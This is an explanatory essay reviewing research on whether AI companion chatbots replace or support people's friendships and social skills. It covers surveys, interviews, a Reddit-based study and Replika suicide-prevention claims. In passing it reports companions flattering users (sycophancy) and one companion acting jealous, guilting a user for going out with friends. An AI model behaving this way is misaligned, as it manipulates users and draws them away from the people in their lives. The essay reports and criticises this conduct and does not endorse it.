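# Do AI companions replace or support effortful human relationships and skills?

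## What AI companions are and how a substitute differs from a scaffold

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies build chatbots for this purpose. Replika appeared in 2017 and had more than 30 million users by August 2024 (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Digital Companionship*). Its users name a character, design its avatar and choose whether it will be a friend or a romantic partner. Character.AI offers conversation with a large cast of invented characters. Many other people find companionship in general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose makers sell them mainly for work, study and looking things up. Whether a chatbot is a companion depends on how a person uses it, so ChatGPT is a companion for someone who confides in it but not for someone who only fixes spreadsheets with it.

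The dispute about AI companions is largely about effort. Keeping a friend requires turning up, listening, forgiving and sometimes giving practical help, while an AI companion requires none of these. Critics fear that people will settle for the easier comfort and let their friendships lapse, along with other demanding pursuits such as meditation or prayer. Defenders think companions can help lonely or anxious people connect with other people. Some researchers expect both outcomes, depending on the user and the product.

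### Company at almost no cost

Companion apps and general assistants overlap more than their advertising suggests. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 101 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, and asked them to rank 16 possible roles for it. Replika users ranked "friend" first, and ChatGPT users ranked "assistant" first. But Replika users also ranked "assistant" level with "partner", and "advisor" slightly above both.

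Users of both products liked some things no human friend could offer, which Manoli and colleagues call constant availability and inexhaustible tolerance. Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, heard much the same from 20 people they recruited on Reddit forums about AI companions. One compared ChatGPT favourably with therapists, who are not available at the moment something goes wrong. Another described panicking at two in the morning about a worry too repetitive to take to a friend again.

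That second remark is about more than when a companion is available. A friend's patience is limited, and a considerate person listens in return. A companion has no troubles of its own to talk about. One of Eom and Renner's interviewees valued being able to speak without burdening anyone. That is a decent motive, but in such a relationship only one side ever needs anything.

Companions also tend to agree with and flatter their users, which researchers call sycophancy. The head of the companion app Nomi.AI told Axios, in *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*, that sycophancy remains the hardest problem in the business. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in the United States, 35% of people who used AI for social or emotional purposes said it sometimes agreed with them too much. Companions agree by default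 but not always, and a woman who regards her Replika character as her husband told Axios that it sometimes disagrees with her and tells her no.

### How many people use them

Published figures run from under a tenth to about four fifths, and much of the spread comes from the question.

The largest recent survey, published in November 2026 by the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, covered people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a sample of more than 16,000, while *Исследование* (Век, 2026), a Russian newspaper's account, gives 15,925. Of the respondents, 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had used it to look something up. Having used AI as a companion is a weaker claim than having an AI companion, and press accounts do not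 consistently distinguish the two.

About 93% had a close friend they saw in person. Gault calls these friendships strong, but Век reports that only 41% of respondents rated theirs high in support and closeness. Because 33% used AI as a companion and only 7% lacked a close in-person friend, at least 26 of every 33 young companion users, or nearly four fifths, had such a friend.

The Elon survey found that 27% of American adults who use the internet were companion users, meaning they had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Amusement was by far the most common purpose, with 66% of companion users having used AI to entertain themselves, while 20% had turned to it when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat. Perhaps 5% of adult internet users (20% of the 27%) had therefore gone to a chatbot out of loneliness. When asked whom they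 would rather talk to, 59% of companion users chose friends and family, 11% chose AI, and 27% valued both about equally.

Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that 35% of 1,000 American adults said yes to a blunter question, "Have you ever used AI companion apps?", though only 8% called themselves frequent users. The 35% seems high given the Elon survey, in which only 8% of companion users had used Character.AI and 83% had used ChatGPT. Many of Verasight's respondents were probably counting ChatGPT as a companion app.

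Far fewer people report an emotional bond with a chatbot than report using one for companionship. In a British and American survey by the independent researcher Walter Pasquarelli, reported by Axios, nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had some experience of using chatbots for companionship. Fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with one, and no other age group had a higher rate. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* describes a survey of Americans aged 18 to 30 in which 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly talked to a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner.

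The range is just as wide for teenagers. Brookings' *Should you have an AI companion* (2025) cites a finding by the charity Common Sense Media that 52% of teenagers regularly used AI for company. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* reports that 19.2% of American adolescents use chatbots when they feel sad, nervous or stressed. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) covers an 11-country survey by the Christian youth organisation Young Life, in which more than a third of adolescents and young adults said they had an AI companion. Most of those who had one said it was easier to open up to than certain friends or family members.

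The claims that "half of teenagers have AI companions" and that "few people are attached to one" can both be true, and people who quote only one of them are usually arguing for a particular view.

### Substitutes and scaffolds

A costly practice is an activity that takes sustained effort and whose benefits come partly from making the effort. Washing clothes by hand doesn't qualify, because the benefit is clean clothes and a machine delivers those just as well. Learning the piano does, because someone who buys a recording instead gets the music but not the ability to play. Friendship seems more like learning the piano. One respondent to the Elon survey, explaining why AI was not quite a friend, wrote that "Giving to others is a very important element in real relationships." How much of friendship's benefit depends on the effort is an empirical question.

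Substitution means using the companion in place of an effortful practice that the person would otherwise have continued. Displacement means giving other people less time or attention because of the time or attention given to a technology. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Someone who gives up meditating because a chatbot calms them faster has substituted the chatbot for a practice without taking time or attention from other people. Someone who calls their sister less because they watch more television has displaced time with her, even if they don't watch television as a replacement for her.

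A scaffold is help that lets someone do what they cannot yet do alone, and that the helper withdraws as they improve. The psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term to the study of learning in 1976, in *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving*. They studied a tutor helping children aged three to five build a pyramid from interlocking wooden blocks. The tutor did the parts the child couldn't, left the rest to the child, and helped less as the child managed more. Wood, Bruner and Ross already saw the risk that a learner might depend too much on the tutor.

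Later writers called the planned withdrawal of help "fading." Without it, the help is no longer a scaffold, and the person may need it indefinitely. Axios lists "training wheels" for human contact among the reasons people turn to companions. The comparison fits only in part, because a parent eventually takes training wheels off, while companion apps usually have no one to withdraw the help.

To find out whether a scaffold worked, one has to look at unaided performance, meaning how well, or how willingly, the person does the thing once the aid is gone. Willingness matters as much as ability here, because a person can be capable of calling a friend and never do it.

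A child who learns to build the pyramid with a tutor later builds the same pyramid, but a person who practises conversation with a chatbot has to use the skill with a different kind of partner, one who gets bored, interrupts and has their own preferences. Psychologists use the term transfer for carrying a skill from one setting to another. Success with an AI companion therefore usually requires the person to manage both without its help and in a harder setting.

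### A shy student and her evenings

Suppose a shy student in her first term at university talks to an AI companion in her room for an hour every evening and finds it comforting. Whether that hour is good or bad for her friendships depends on facts that nobody could learn by watching it.

Suppose that until October she spent those evenings in the shared kitchen, saying little, and on Thursdays made herself go to choir, dreading the walk there but enjoying the walk back. By December she has dropped both. When the app goes down for a week, she returns to both. In this version the companion was a substitute, because it replaced an effortful practice she would otherwise have kept up. It also displaced people, since her neighbours and the other singers saw less of her.

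Now suppose she spends the hour rehearsing ways to ask a classmate to lunch. She then asks twice and gets one refusal and one yes. By March she invites people without rehearsing and opens the app perhaps once a week. That companion was a scaffold, because her use fell while her unaided performance rose. A scaffold requires both changes. If in March she still cannot send an invitation without an hour's preparation, she may have more lunches than before, but the help has not faded and she would lose most of them in an outage.

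Suppose a woman spends an hour talking to an AI companion when she would otherwise have watched a video alone. The companion took no time away from other people and neither harmed nor helped her friendships, so it is neither a substitute nor a scaffold. It may still be worth having for the comfort it gives.

Real cases will be harder to classify. She might be alone in any case in October, but by February the people down the corridor may have started knocking on her door. The same hour on the app then becomes a substitute, even though she uses it the same way. She may also get better at small talk but want less of it. Eom and Renner heard from people whose use had grown or held steady and from people who had drifted away from their companions, over periods from four months to five years.

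### What each kind of study can show

All three versions of the student would tell a pollster in November that they are shy, use a companion daily and find it helpful. This is the basic weakness of a one-off survey, in which researchers question a sample once. It can show how common something is and what tends to go with it, but not what caused it. Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others. Its researchers, quoted by Gault, said they could not determine whether loneliness led to the AI use, whether the AI affected their social lives, or whether other circumstances explained the link. One plausible circumstance is having no trusted adult outside the family. In Gallup's data, young people without one were more likely to have no close friends, online or off, and a teenager in that position might well be lonely and also try a chatbot.

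Asking people to judge the effect on themselves does not solve this problem. They can honestly report how they feel about their chatbots, but they can't observe what their lives would have been like without them. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), 10% of American adults said chatbots had eased their loneliness, 5% said chatbots had made it worse, 45% saw no change, and 40% had never talked to one.

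In a repeated survey, researchers ask the same people the same questions several times, usually months apart. They can then see what came first and compare each person's answers with their earlier ones, which removes the influence of anything that stays constant for that person, such as temperament or upbringing. Things that change can still mislead them. For example, a break-up may lead someone to start using an AI companion and leave their weekends empty in the same fortnight, and the data will look as if one caused the other.

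Experiments address this by assigning some participants at random to use a chatbot and others to do something else. The groups start out alike on average, so a later difference too large to be luck must come from the assignment. The result depends on what the comparison group does. A chatbot may help more than sitting idle but less than a phone call with a stranger, and a trial that compares two chatbots cannot show whether using one is better than using none. Participants are also often people who would never have chosen a companion, and they use it for only a few weeks, so the results may not apply to someone in their third year with Replika.

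A deactivation experiment works in the opposite direction, by recruiting existing users and randomly assigning some of them to stop for a time. This is the most informative design for studying substitution because it shows what people do once the companion is gone, such as spending the evening with other people, skipping a lunch they would have rehearsed with the companion, or watching videos. But people who can't bear to stop won't sign up, and 24% of the companion users in the Elon survey said they would greatly miss talking to AI about personal matters. A few weeks may also be too short to revive a friendship that has been lapsing for a year.

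Both kinds of trial normally report an average, which can conceal opposite effects on different people. If a trial took the companion away from all three versions of the student in November, while the one who rehearses still needed her rehearsals, the one who gave up choir would gain two hours a week with other people, the one who rehearses would lose two, and the one with the videos would see no change. The average effect would be zero, but it would be wrong to conclude that companions made no difference to the first two. Researchers can look for such differences by comparing subgroups, but that takes far more participants than detecting an average effect.

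### Loneliness, and how large an effect is

Loneliness is the distress of having fewer or poorer relationships than one wants, so people can be lonely without being alone. One of Eom and Renner's interviewees dealt with more than a hundred people a day at work but, after a divorce, missed having anyone who really knew them.

Loneliness can be a passing feeling or a condition that lasts months or years, and studies measure the two differently. Researchers measure the feeling by asking how lonely someone feels right now, and the condition by asking how often someone lacks company or feels left out. A chat with an AI companion could plausibly relieve someone's loneliness every Sunday evening without changing the lasting condition. A claim that companions reduce loneliness therefore needs to specify which kind was measured and how long afterwards.

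Studies also use different questionnaires, with different scales, so a drop of two points in one study cannot be set beside a drop of two points in another. The usual remedy is to divide the difference by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people differ on the scale:

$$\text{effect in SD units} = \frac{\text{average of one group} - \text{average of the other}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

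In a study by Manoli and colleagues, Replika users averaged 4.26 on loneliness over the past week and ChatGPT users averaged 3.31. The SD was a little over 3, so the 0.95-point gap is 0.30 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average Replika user was lonelier than about 62% of the ChatGPT users, where 50% would mean no difference. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. An effect of 0.2 SD would put the figure at 58%, and 0.8 would put it at 79%. With this many people, the gap could also be due to chance, as it fell just short of statistical significance once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

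## The case that companions crowd out human relationships

Critics who fear that AI companions crowd out friendship don't usually imagine anyone deciding to give up their friends. They imagine a drift, and their argument has five premises:

1. Companions supply some of what friends supply, such as attention, comfort and someone to tell things to.
2. They supply it for far less effort.
3. People drift towards the cheaper source.
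4. They then see other people less, get worse at dealing with them and lose patience with the friction they bring.
5. What they lose is worth more than the comfort they gain.

Invented numbers can illustrate the drift. Suppose that calling a friend gives a woman 10 points of comfort but takes 6 points of effort, because she has to find a time and hear about his boss first. A chat with her AI companion gives 6 points of comfort and takes 1 point of effort. The friend comforts her more, but after subtracting the effort, the chat leaves her with 5 points and the call with only 4, so she opens the app. Six months later the friend has stopped calling, and calling him feels awkward enough to take 8 points of effort. The call would now leave her with 2 points, while the chat still leaves her with 5. On these numbers, though, the chat was the better choice every evening. Critics can show that she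 has lost something only if friendship provides something besides an evening's comfort.

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this case before modern chatbots existed. In *Alone Together* (2011), a book about social robots and life online, Turkle warned of an illusion of companionship without the demands of friendship. On this view, those demands are part of friendship, so a product that removes them also removes some of the friendship. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises Turkle's further worry that people will gradually stop distinguishing real relationships from simulated ones as machines get better at displaying care.

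Malfacini (2025), in *The impacts of companion AI on human relationships*, is concerned with social deskilling, the loss of social skills through lack of practice. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, use fifty years of research on close relationships to identify what a relationship with a chatbot lacks. They argue mainly that a chatbot makes only superficial requests, so its user never has to negotiate, compromise or give something up for it. Talayeh Aledavood, a lecturer at Aalto University in Finland, thinks companions also change how people see everyone else. In *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, a news item from the Helsinki research institute HIIT, Aledavood says that a companion's unflagging support "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships" and that over time people stop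 reaching out.

### What companions can and cannot supply

Some users get from a companion what others get from friends. In one survey that Smith and colleagues review, 101 Replika users rated their relationship with Replika as closer and more satisfying than their relationships with a colleague, an acquaintance or a close friend, but not than their relationship with a close family member. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a survey of American teenagers in which a third had chosen an AI companion over a person for a serious conversation, and 31% found talking to AI at least as satisfying as talking to friends.

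About two thirds of the teenagers did not find it as satisfying, and Smith and colleagues offer a reason. They describe an experiment in which people spent 20 minutes with a stranger face to face, with a stranger online, or with Replika. The Replika conversations were the most positive in tone, but participants liked the human partners more and thought them more responsive. People choose whom to take an interest in, whereas Replika shows interest in anyone who downloads it. Friends also help each other in practical ways, such as bringing food when one of them is ill.

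Critics must show that AI companions are good enough for people to choose them over friends, yet poor enough that people lose something by doing so. Both can be true, just as crisps can replace dinner and nourish people less. However, not every shortcoming of a chatbot supports the critics' case, because the more a companion can't provide, the more reason people have to keep their friends.

### Cheap, but not free

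Some users agree with the critics that AI companions take less effort than people. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romance with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25. An 18-year-old man said that real people require small talk and physical effort, but "with AI, it's instant, immediate, and very easy." He did most of the talking and never really asked his chatbot how she felt. A 21-year-old woman liked not having to validate anyone else's emotions.

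Aledavood goes further, claiming that companions make human relationships feel like more effort. This matters because if people choose companions only because they take less effort, taking the companion away should send people back to their friends. If companions have also made friends feel like harder work, some of the damage will remain after the app is gone. The study didn't measure how much effort users felt human relationships took. The claim is an interpretation of what some users said in interviews, and experiments on felt effort would test it better.

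Companions also have drawbacks. Some charge a subscription, and many forget what users have told them, so users have to explain things like a family quarrel again. Some act jealous. One of the 30 people Pang and colleagues interviewed said her companion went quiet whenever she mentioned going out with close female friends, and told her it hoped she wouldn't forget it. She felt guilty, as if she were betraying it. A user in another study felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot.

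These cases weaken the premise that companions take almost no effort, but they don't help the companions' defenders much. A clingy companion can keep someone from their friends by making them feel guilty, just as an easy one can by being convenient. Pang and colleagues suggest building some friction into companions, but it would have to be something other than clinginess.

### Do people drift?

Some users say that AI companions have made them less interested in their other relationships. Pang and colleagues interviewed 30 people in romances with chatbots, recruited from a Chinese-language online community. Eight acknowledged that they had less motivation to engage with friends and family. One had begun sending photos of scenery and good food to the companion first. Another interacted less with her dog because a simulated pet made no mess. In Chen and Hiniker's study, a 23-year-old woman said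 she was less interested in talking to her boyfriend and called him "probably the biggest victim of that."

Some users did not find that AI companions crowded out their human relationships. Eight people in Pang and colleagues' study thought an AI partner and a human one could coexist, and one said that the human relationship had improved once the AI took some of the stress. Two of these eight were also among the eight who felt less drawn to friends and family. In Chen and Hiniker's study, a woman who had turned to a chatbot after a break-up deleted it about two months later. By then she was going out with her friends more and no longer needed the distraction.

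Teenagers' accounts are just as mixed. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably by teenagers. One user wrote that a chatbot gave them most of what they wanted, which made it harder for real people to meet their expectations. Another had practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then told a crush how they felt. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026) describes a teenager who confided in an AI about things they kept from friends and family, and another who felt appreciated by ChatGPT and Gemini until they decided that it was like talking to a mirror.

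None of this shows how common the drift is. Namvarpour and colleagues searched for posts about overreliance and gave extra points to those that combined attachment with social impairment, so they were bound to find many cases. *What Parents Can See* (2026) gives a better clue by comparing posts in forums for parents and for teenagers. Lost contact with other people came up at a rate of roughly 9% in both groups, while attachment and dependence came up at 16% among parents and 19% among teenagers. The parents mostly missed talking to their own children, while the teenagers described spending less time with, and confiding less in, friends and romantic partners as well as parents. Even the 9% is a share of what people chose to post about, and people whose friendships are going well have little reason to post.

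There is also evidence that many people get bored with companions. Smith and colleagues review three studies that followed people with little or no experience of them. In one, new Replika users chatted for about 20 minutes on the first day and about 10 from the third day onwards. In another, people felt less drawn to the chatbot and confided in it less over three weeks. If use falls this quickly, it is unlikely to take much time away from other people. But these participants had not gone looking for a companion, and people who do may stay interested for longer. Seven of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants broke up with their companions, and five of those seven went back.

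Many of the people who do seek out AI companions had no human company to lose. Most of Chen and Hiniker's participants described a lack of supportive family relationships, and one student with no family or friends nearby found it hard to connect with her peers. A companion can't displace friends these people don't have, but it might keep them from making any, if loneliness is what pushes people to go out and the companion relieves just enough of it to keep them at home. That is plausible, but none of these studies tests it. Most of the young companion users in Gallup's survey did have a close friend they saw in person, so the objection that users have no company to lose doesn't apply to them.

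### The Aalto-led study

Aledavood's claim is based on the most ambitious attempt to go beyond self-reports, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected the Reddit histories of people who had written phrases such as "my Replika", covering the year before and the year after each person's first post or comment in a Replika forum. They did the same for two comparison groups, one that had posted in forums about the voice assistants Alexa and Google Assistant, and one that had posted in general forums about films and cute animals.

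People who join a Replika forum differ from people who like films, so the researchers matched them. From each person's earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of distress, a statistical model estimated how likely that person was to be a Replika user. The researchers then compared only people with similar estimates, which left 1,984 Replika users, 5,657 voice-assistant users and 6,770 others. Software trained on forums such as r/lonely and r/SuicideWatch judged whether each post sounded lonely or suicidal. Finally, the researchers compared how much each group had changed:

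$$\text{estimated effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{Replika users}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{comparison users}}$$

Lonely language rose among Replika users by 0.19 SD relative to the voice-assistant users and by 0.14 SD relative to the other comparison group. Suicidal language rose by 0.12 and 0.19 SD, respectively. All four differences are below 0.2 SD, the usual threshold for a small effect. They look much larger as percentages (106% for loneliness relative to the voice-assistant users), presumably because few posts sound lonely. Replika users also wrote more about relationships. Their anxious language fell relative to the voice-assistant users and did not clearly differ from that of the other group.

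The paper's table of average changes suggests that lonely language barely changed among the Replika users and "rose" only relative to the two comparison groups, where it fell. The method counts this difference as an effect, on the assumption that the Replika users would otherwise have seen the same fall. That assumption fails if many of them joined the forum in the middle of a divorce. The result for suicidal language is more worrying, because it went up among the Replika users themselves while it went down in the other groups.

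Several other things could have produced these results. The researchers compared people before and after their first forum post, which may have come months after they started using Replika. They gathered each person's entire Reddit history, which seems to include posts in Replika forums, where people explain how lonely they were when they downloaded the app. Such posts can't appear in the year before the first forum post. The researchers also found their Replika users through posts from January 2023 onwards. In February 2023 the company removed erotic role-play from the app, and the moderators of its main forum pinned suicide hotlines as users grieved. People who first posted that month may have been reacting to losing a companion rather than to having one.

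The study also provides little evidence about contact with other people, because Reddit posts don't record users' offline social lives. The nearest measure was how often people replied to others rather than starting posts. It fell among Replika users relative to the voice-assistant group but rose relative to the other comparison group. HIIT calls the work one of the first causal examinations of its kind, but Yuan and colleagues write that it cannot establish true causality.

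The claim that people stop reaching out therefore depends on the 15 interviews, and largely on one woman aged 18 to 24. She no longer saw the need for a circle of friends and said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." She had tried to put human connection first, but it never worked and she ended up in bed chatting to Replika. She was married or had a partner, so the objection that users have nobody anyway does not obviously apply to her. That objection does fit a man whose chatbot advised him to look for more people when there was no one with him. A third interviewee, whose conversations with a friend kept fizzling out, rehearsed them with a fictional character who resembled her and found that it helped.

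### Skill and patience

There is even less evidence that companions erode social skills. Smith and colleagues take the danger seriously, but write that it "remains to be documented" whether relationships with chatbots can cause social skills to decay. They also discuss a theory that lonely and anxious people, who are also the people drawn to companions, are most at risk because technology takes away the little face-to-face practice they get.

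One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, a 21-year-old woman, describes something close to deskilling. After months of constant validation, she found it difficult to comfort people going through a hard time. But she also said that her companion had taught her to pause before lashing out, and that she was now more patient when others lashed out at her. Another 21-year-old woman stopped going on calls with her friends and spent her nights texting Replika. Then she started college, still encouraged by its pep talks, and made many good friends she might otherwise have felt too awkward to approach. An interviewer would have recorded displacement in the summer and the opposite in the autumn.

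Settling the question would require observing how users interact with other people before and after months of companion use, rather than asking them how they are doing.

Whether losing patience with other people is bad, as the critics also assume, depends on what a person had been putting up with. One man, whose former girlfriend hadn't liked him talking to anyone, was confused at first when his companion encouraged it. A woman whose ex never listened decided after using a chatbot that she wanted someone who would. In both cases, lower tolerance looks like progress. It looks worse in the man who now wished for a partner who was "a little more obedient", or the 19-year-old who thought people fell short of Grok, his "perfect model".

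### Comfort gained against friendship lost

The final premise is that the loss outweighs the comfort. Smith and colleagues make most of the case for it by pointing to the benefits of giving. Making sacrifices for a partner can bring positive emotions and improve the relationship, and people who support others tend to live longer. A companion has no real needs, so its user misses these benefits. However, these findings come from relationships between humans, and healthy people are better able to look after others, so some of the link with long life would exist even if giving had no effect. No one knows how much less a typical user gives to other people, either. The woman in the invented example loses a great deal if she stops ringing her friend altogether, but very little if she rings on Sundays instead of Wednesdays.

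However, companions can also provide substantial comfort. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants was curled up on the floor crying before an exam, sure that no human could help, when her companion calmed her down. Another, who had depression and anxiety, took her medication more regularly because her companion nudged her. One of the people Pang and colleagues interviewed had left a violent partner and considered suicide, and she credited an AI with restoring her confidence. For her, that help would outweigh a few missed evenings with friends. These people were judging the effects on their own lives, as were those who felt they had lost something.

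If companions make some users suicidal, that harm would outweigh a great deal of comfort, so the rise in suicidal language in the Aalto-led study needs testing with better data than Reddit posts. Keeler and Murphy (2026), in *Chatbots and human-human relationships*, treat the harms they fear, including less contact between people, as possibilities that researchers have yet to investigate properly. That fairly describes the argument's last two premises. The first two are largely right, and some people do drift towards companions, though nobody has shown how many.

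## The case that companions help people reach one another

Defenders of AI companions agree that a companion is easier company than a person, but they see this as an advantage because the people who most need company often find other people the most difficult. The optimistic view, which researchers call the stimulation hypothesis, is that a technology that eases loneliness may also help its users make new friends and get on better with the ones they have. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), though mainly about risks, acknowledges that well-designed companions might help people bring more maturity and skill to their relationships.

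A companion could help people reach one another by providing company to someone who has nobody else, letting someone rehearse a difficult conversation without being judged, or lifting someone's mood or confidence enough to make approaching people easier. The person still has to spend time with others afterwards, and there is much more evidence about these forms of help than about whether people then do so.

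### Company for people who have none

Social compensation is the idea that people with few human ties gain most from company provided by technology. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, found a pattern that fits this idea in a survey of 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, 168 of whom used AI for companionship. Users were less lonely than non-users in similar circumstances. The difference on a short loneliness scale was about 1.6 points among people with fairly weak human ties and 0.7 points among people with fairly strong ones. But users who depended more on the AI were lonelier than those who depended on it less. Because people were surveyed only once, the study can't show whether the AI relieved anyone's loneliness or whether anyone went on to see more people.

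Time with an AI companion can lead someone back to people only if feeling less lonely makes them more likely to seek others out. A companion might relieve just enough loneliness that they stay in, but loneliness can also keep people at home. Chen and colleagues cite the psychologists Hawkley and Cacioppo, who describe how lonely people become more alert to social threats and expect encounters to go badly. Someone in that state might need a few pleasant conversations, even with a chatbot, before they can face a person.

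Grohol (2026), in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, draws on an older review of loneliness and internet use to distinguish between using a companion as a bridge to other people and using it as a retreat from them. The review found that online contact could help people reconnect, but that people who already found human contact unpleasant or threatening sometimes went online to avoid others and became more isolated. This is a problem for defenders of companions, because these are some of the people they most hope to help.

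### Rehearsal without judgement

People sometimes tell a machine things they don't tell other people. Grohol describes an experiment in which people who talked to a computer agent disclosed more, including symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress, than people who talked to a human interviewer. The first group seems to have opened up because they knew they were talking to a machine.

A woman who dreads telling her brother that she won't lend him money again can rehearse the conversation with a chatbot first, as many times as she likes. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, cites a survey in which 18% of American teenagers used AI companions to practise social interactions. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) cites users who said that companions helped them rehearse ways of coping and stay steadier when dealing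 with people.

The rehearsal helps only if the woman eventually rings her brother and what she practised still works when he answers. An agreeable chatbot is a poor substitute for him because it may accept her refusal at once, while he brings up what she owes him from 2019. And if she fears being judged, practising where nobody can judge her leaves out the frightening part, so she may find good words and still not dare to say them. Chatbots designed for training can do better. Axios mentions one called Noora, whose autistic users carried empathy skills over into real conversations, but unlike most companions, Noora was designed for rehearsal.

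### A lift in mood or confidence

De Freitas borrows two terms from attachment theory, which began as an account of the bond between infants and their caregivers. A safe haven is someone to turn to when upset, and a secure base is someone whose support gives a person the confidence to explore. A companion that only comforts its user is a safe haven. To send the user back to other people, it must also be a secure base, and De Freitas calls the evidence that companions can do this the most tentative part of the case. The best evidence comes from a six-week study in which students with a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely, and felt more connected to their university, than students without one. This is encouraging, but feeling connected to a university isn't the same as spending time with other people.

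The added confidence also has to last. Encouragement from a companion one night does little for a party days later if the effect has faded by morning or disappears after the first lukewarm reply. And the person has to use that confidence with other people. The young adults Chen and Hiniker interviewed said their companions' constant validation made them more confident and less anxious, yet some of them lost interest in human partners.

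### The early Replika studies

Marita Skjuve, a researcher at the Norwegian institute SINTEF, took the first close look at companion users. She interviewed 18 Replika users and published the results with three colleagues in 2021. SINTEF's *Could a chatbot be your friend or romantic partner?* describes eleven men and seven women from around the world, with an average age of 36. Most had downloaded the app out of curiosity and grown close to it. Many said they understood themselves better. One woman took up her old hobbies again after her Replika kept encouraging her to.

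Another user gave the clearest early testimony for the stimulation hypothesis, saying that being at ease with Replika had made it easier to talk to people too. The same user said they could never bring themselves to delete it. They still had Replika's help, so nobody knows how they would have managed without it. Skjuve also thought that Replika might have led some users to isolate themselves more, though they did not see this as a bad thing.

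Skjuve had recruited them through places such as Facebook pages for Replika users, which people who had tried the app and disliked it were unlikely to visit. A follow-up, *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* (2022), tracked 25 users over 12 weeks and found that closeness to Replika usually grew gradually, though this varied a lot from person to person. The study examined how people bond with a chatbot, so it doesn't show how that bond affects their other relationships.

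*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) used a far larger sample. In late 2021, the researchers surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month, recruiting them by email from a list of the app's users. By the study's loneliness scale, 90% were lonely and 43% were severely or very severely lonely, yet 90% also felt they had medium to high support from other people.

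The survey asked students how Replika had affected their human relationships. About 23% said it stimulated their contact with people, 8% said it displaced that contact, and 69% reported neither. Maples and colleagues stress that the first group is about three times the size of the second, but the third is more than twice the size of the other two combined. Perhaps most of the students in that third group had noticed no change. But if a quarter of them had drifted away from people without reporting it, displacement would have been more common than stimulation.

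The study is best known for finding that thirty students, or 3%, volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One wrote that on at least one occasion it had been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life". The paper's abstract describes this more weakly, as halting suicidal thoughts. These thirty were more likely than the other students to be depressed. Of the thirty, 37% reported engaging more with people because of Replika, while 13% reported engaging less.

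If even a few of the thirty were right, the app did something very important. But the study had no control group, so nobody can say how many would have got through without it, perhaps by calling a friend. At the time, Replika also referred users who mentioned suicide to crisis lines, so some may owe their lives partly to a person who answered. The sample also left out anyone who had got worse and quit within a month, and it could not include anyone who had died. Maples and colleagues warn of selection bias and ask for further study before anyone draws conclusions.

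### What later work changed

Laestadius (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, analysed Replika users' accounts and found that the features that helped people could also harm them, in ways that resembled a bad human relationship. The Aalto-led study of Reddit posts later found more suicidal language among Replika users. An app could save some people and make others worse, so this finding doesn't refute the thirty students' accounts, but it makes them a poor guide to the average user. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* presents the 3% alongside a test of 29 commercial chatbots, none of which responded adequately to a crisis.

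The newest studies tend to count against the claim that AI companions increase human contact. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companion use to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), people who stopped using AI socialised more. Controlled trials do provide decent evidence, though, that a chat relieves loneliness for the moment. It is less clear whether the relief lasts, and *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 sources, describes the evidence on that as still emerging.

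### When comfort is enough

Another defence of companions is that the comfort they give is worth having even if none of the routes works. Nobody thinks a radio has failed because its owner didn't make friends through it. For someone who is 85, widowed and mostly housebound, it may not matter whether a companion builds social skills.

Much of the evidence here concerns ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot for older people that resembles a lamp. It starts conversations, reminds users to take their medicine and makes video calls. Fortune (2023) describes a New York woman named Elicati who had lost her husband of 65 years the previous November. She wondered whether she "could have made it" through the following months without ElliQ. When she fell and called out, the robot responded by phoning her neighbour and then her daughter, who lived in another state.

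New York's Office for the Aging gives the robots away and has overstated their results. In WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023), its acting director, Greg Olsen, credits the programme with a 95% reduction in loneliness. But according to Grover and Burt (2026), in *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here*, the manufacturer, Intuition Robotics, says that 95% of participants reported feeling less lonely. That could be true even if each of them felt only slightly less lonely.

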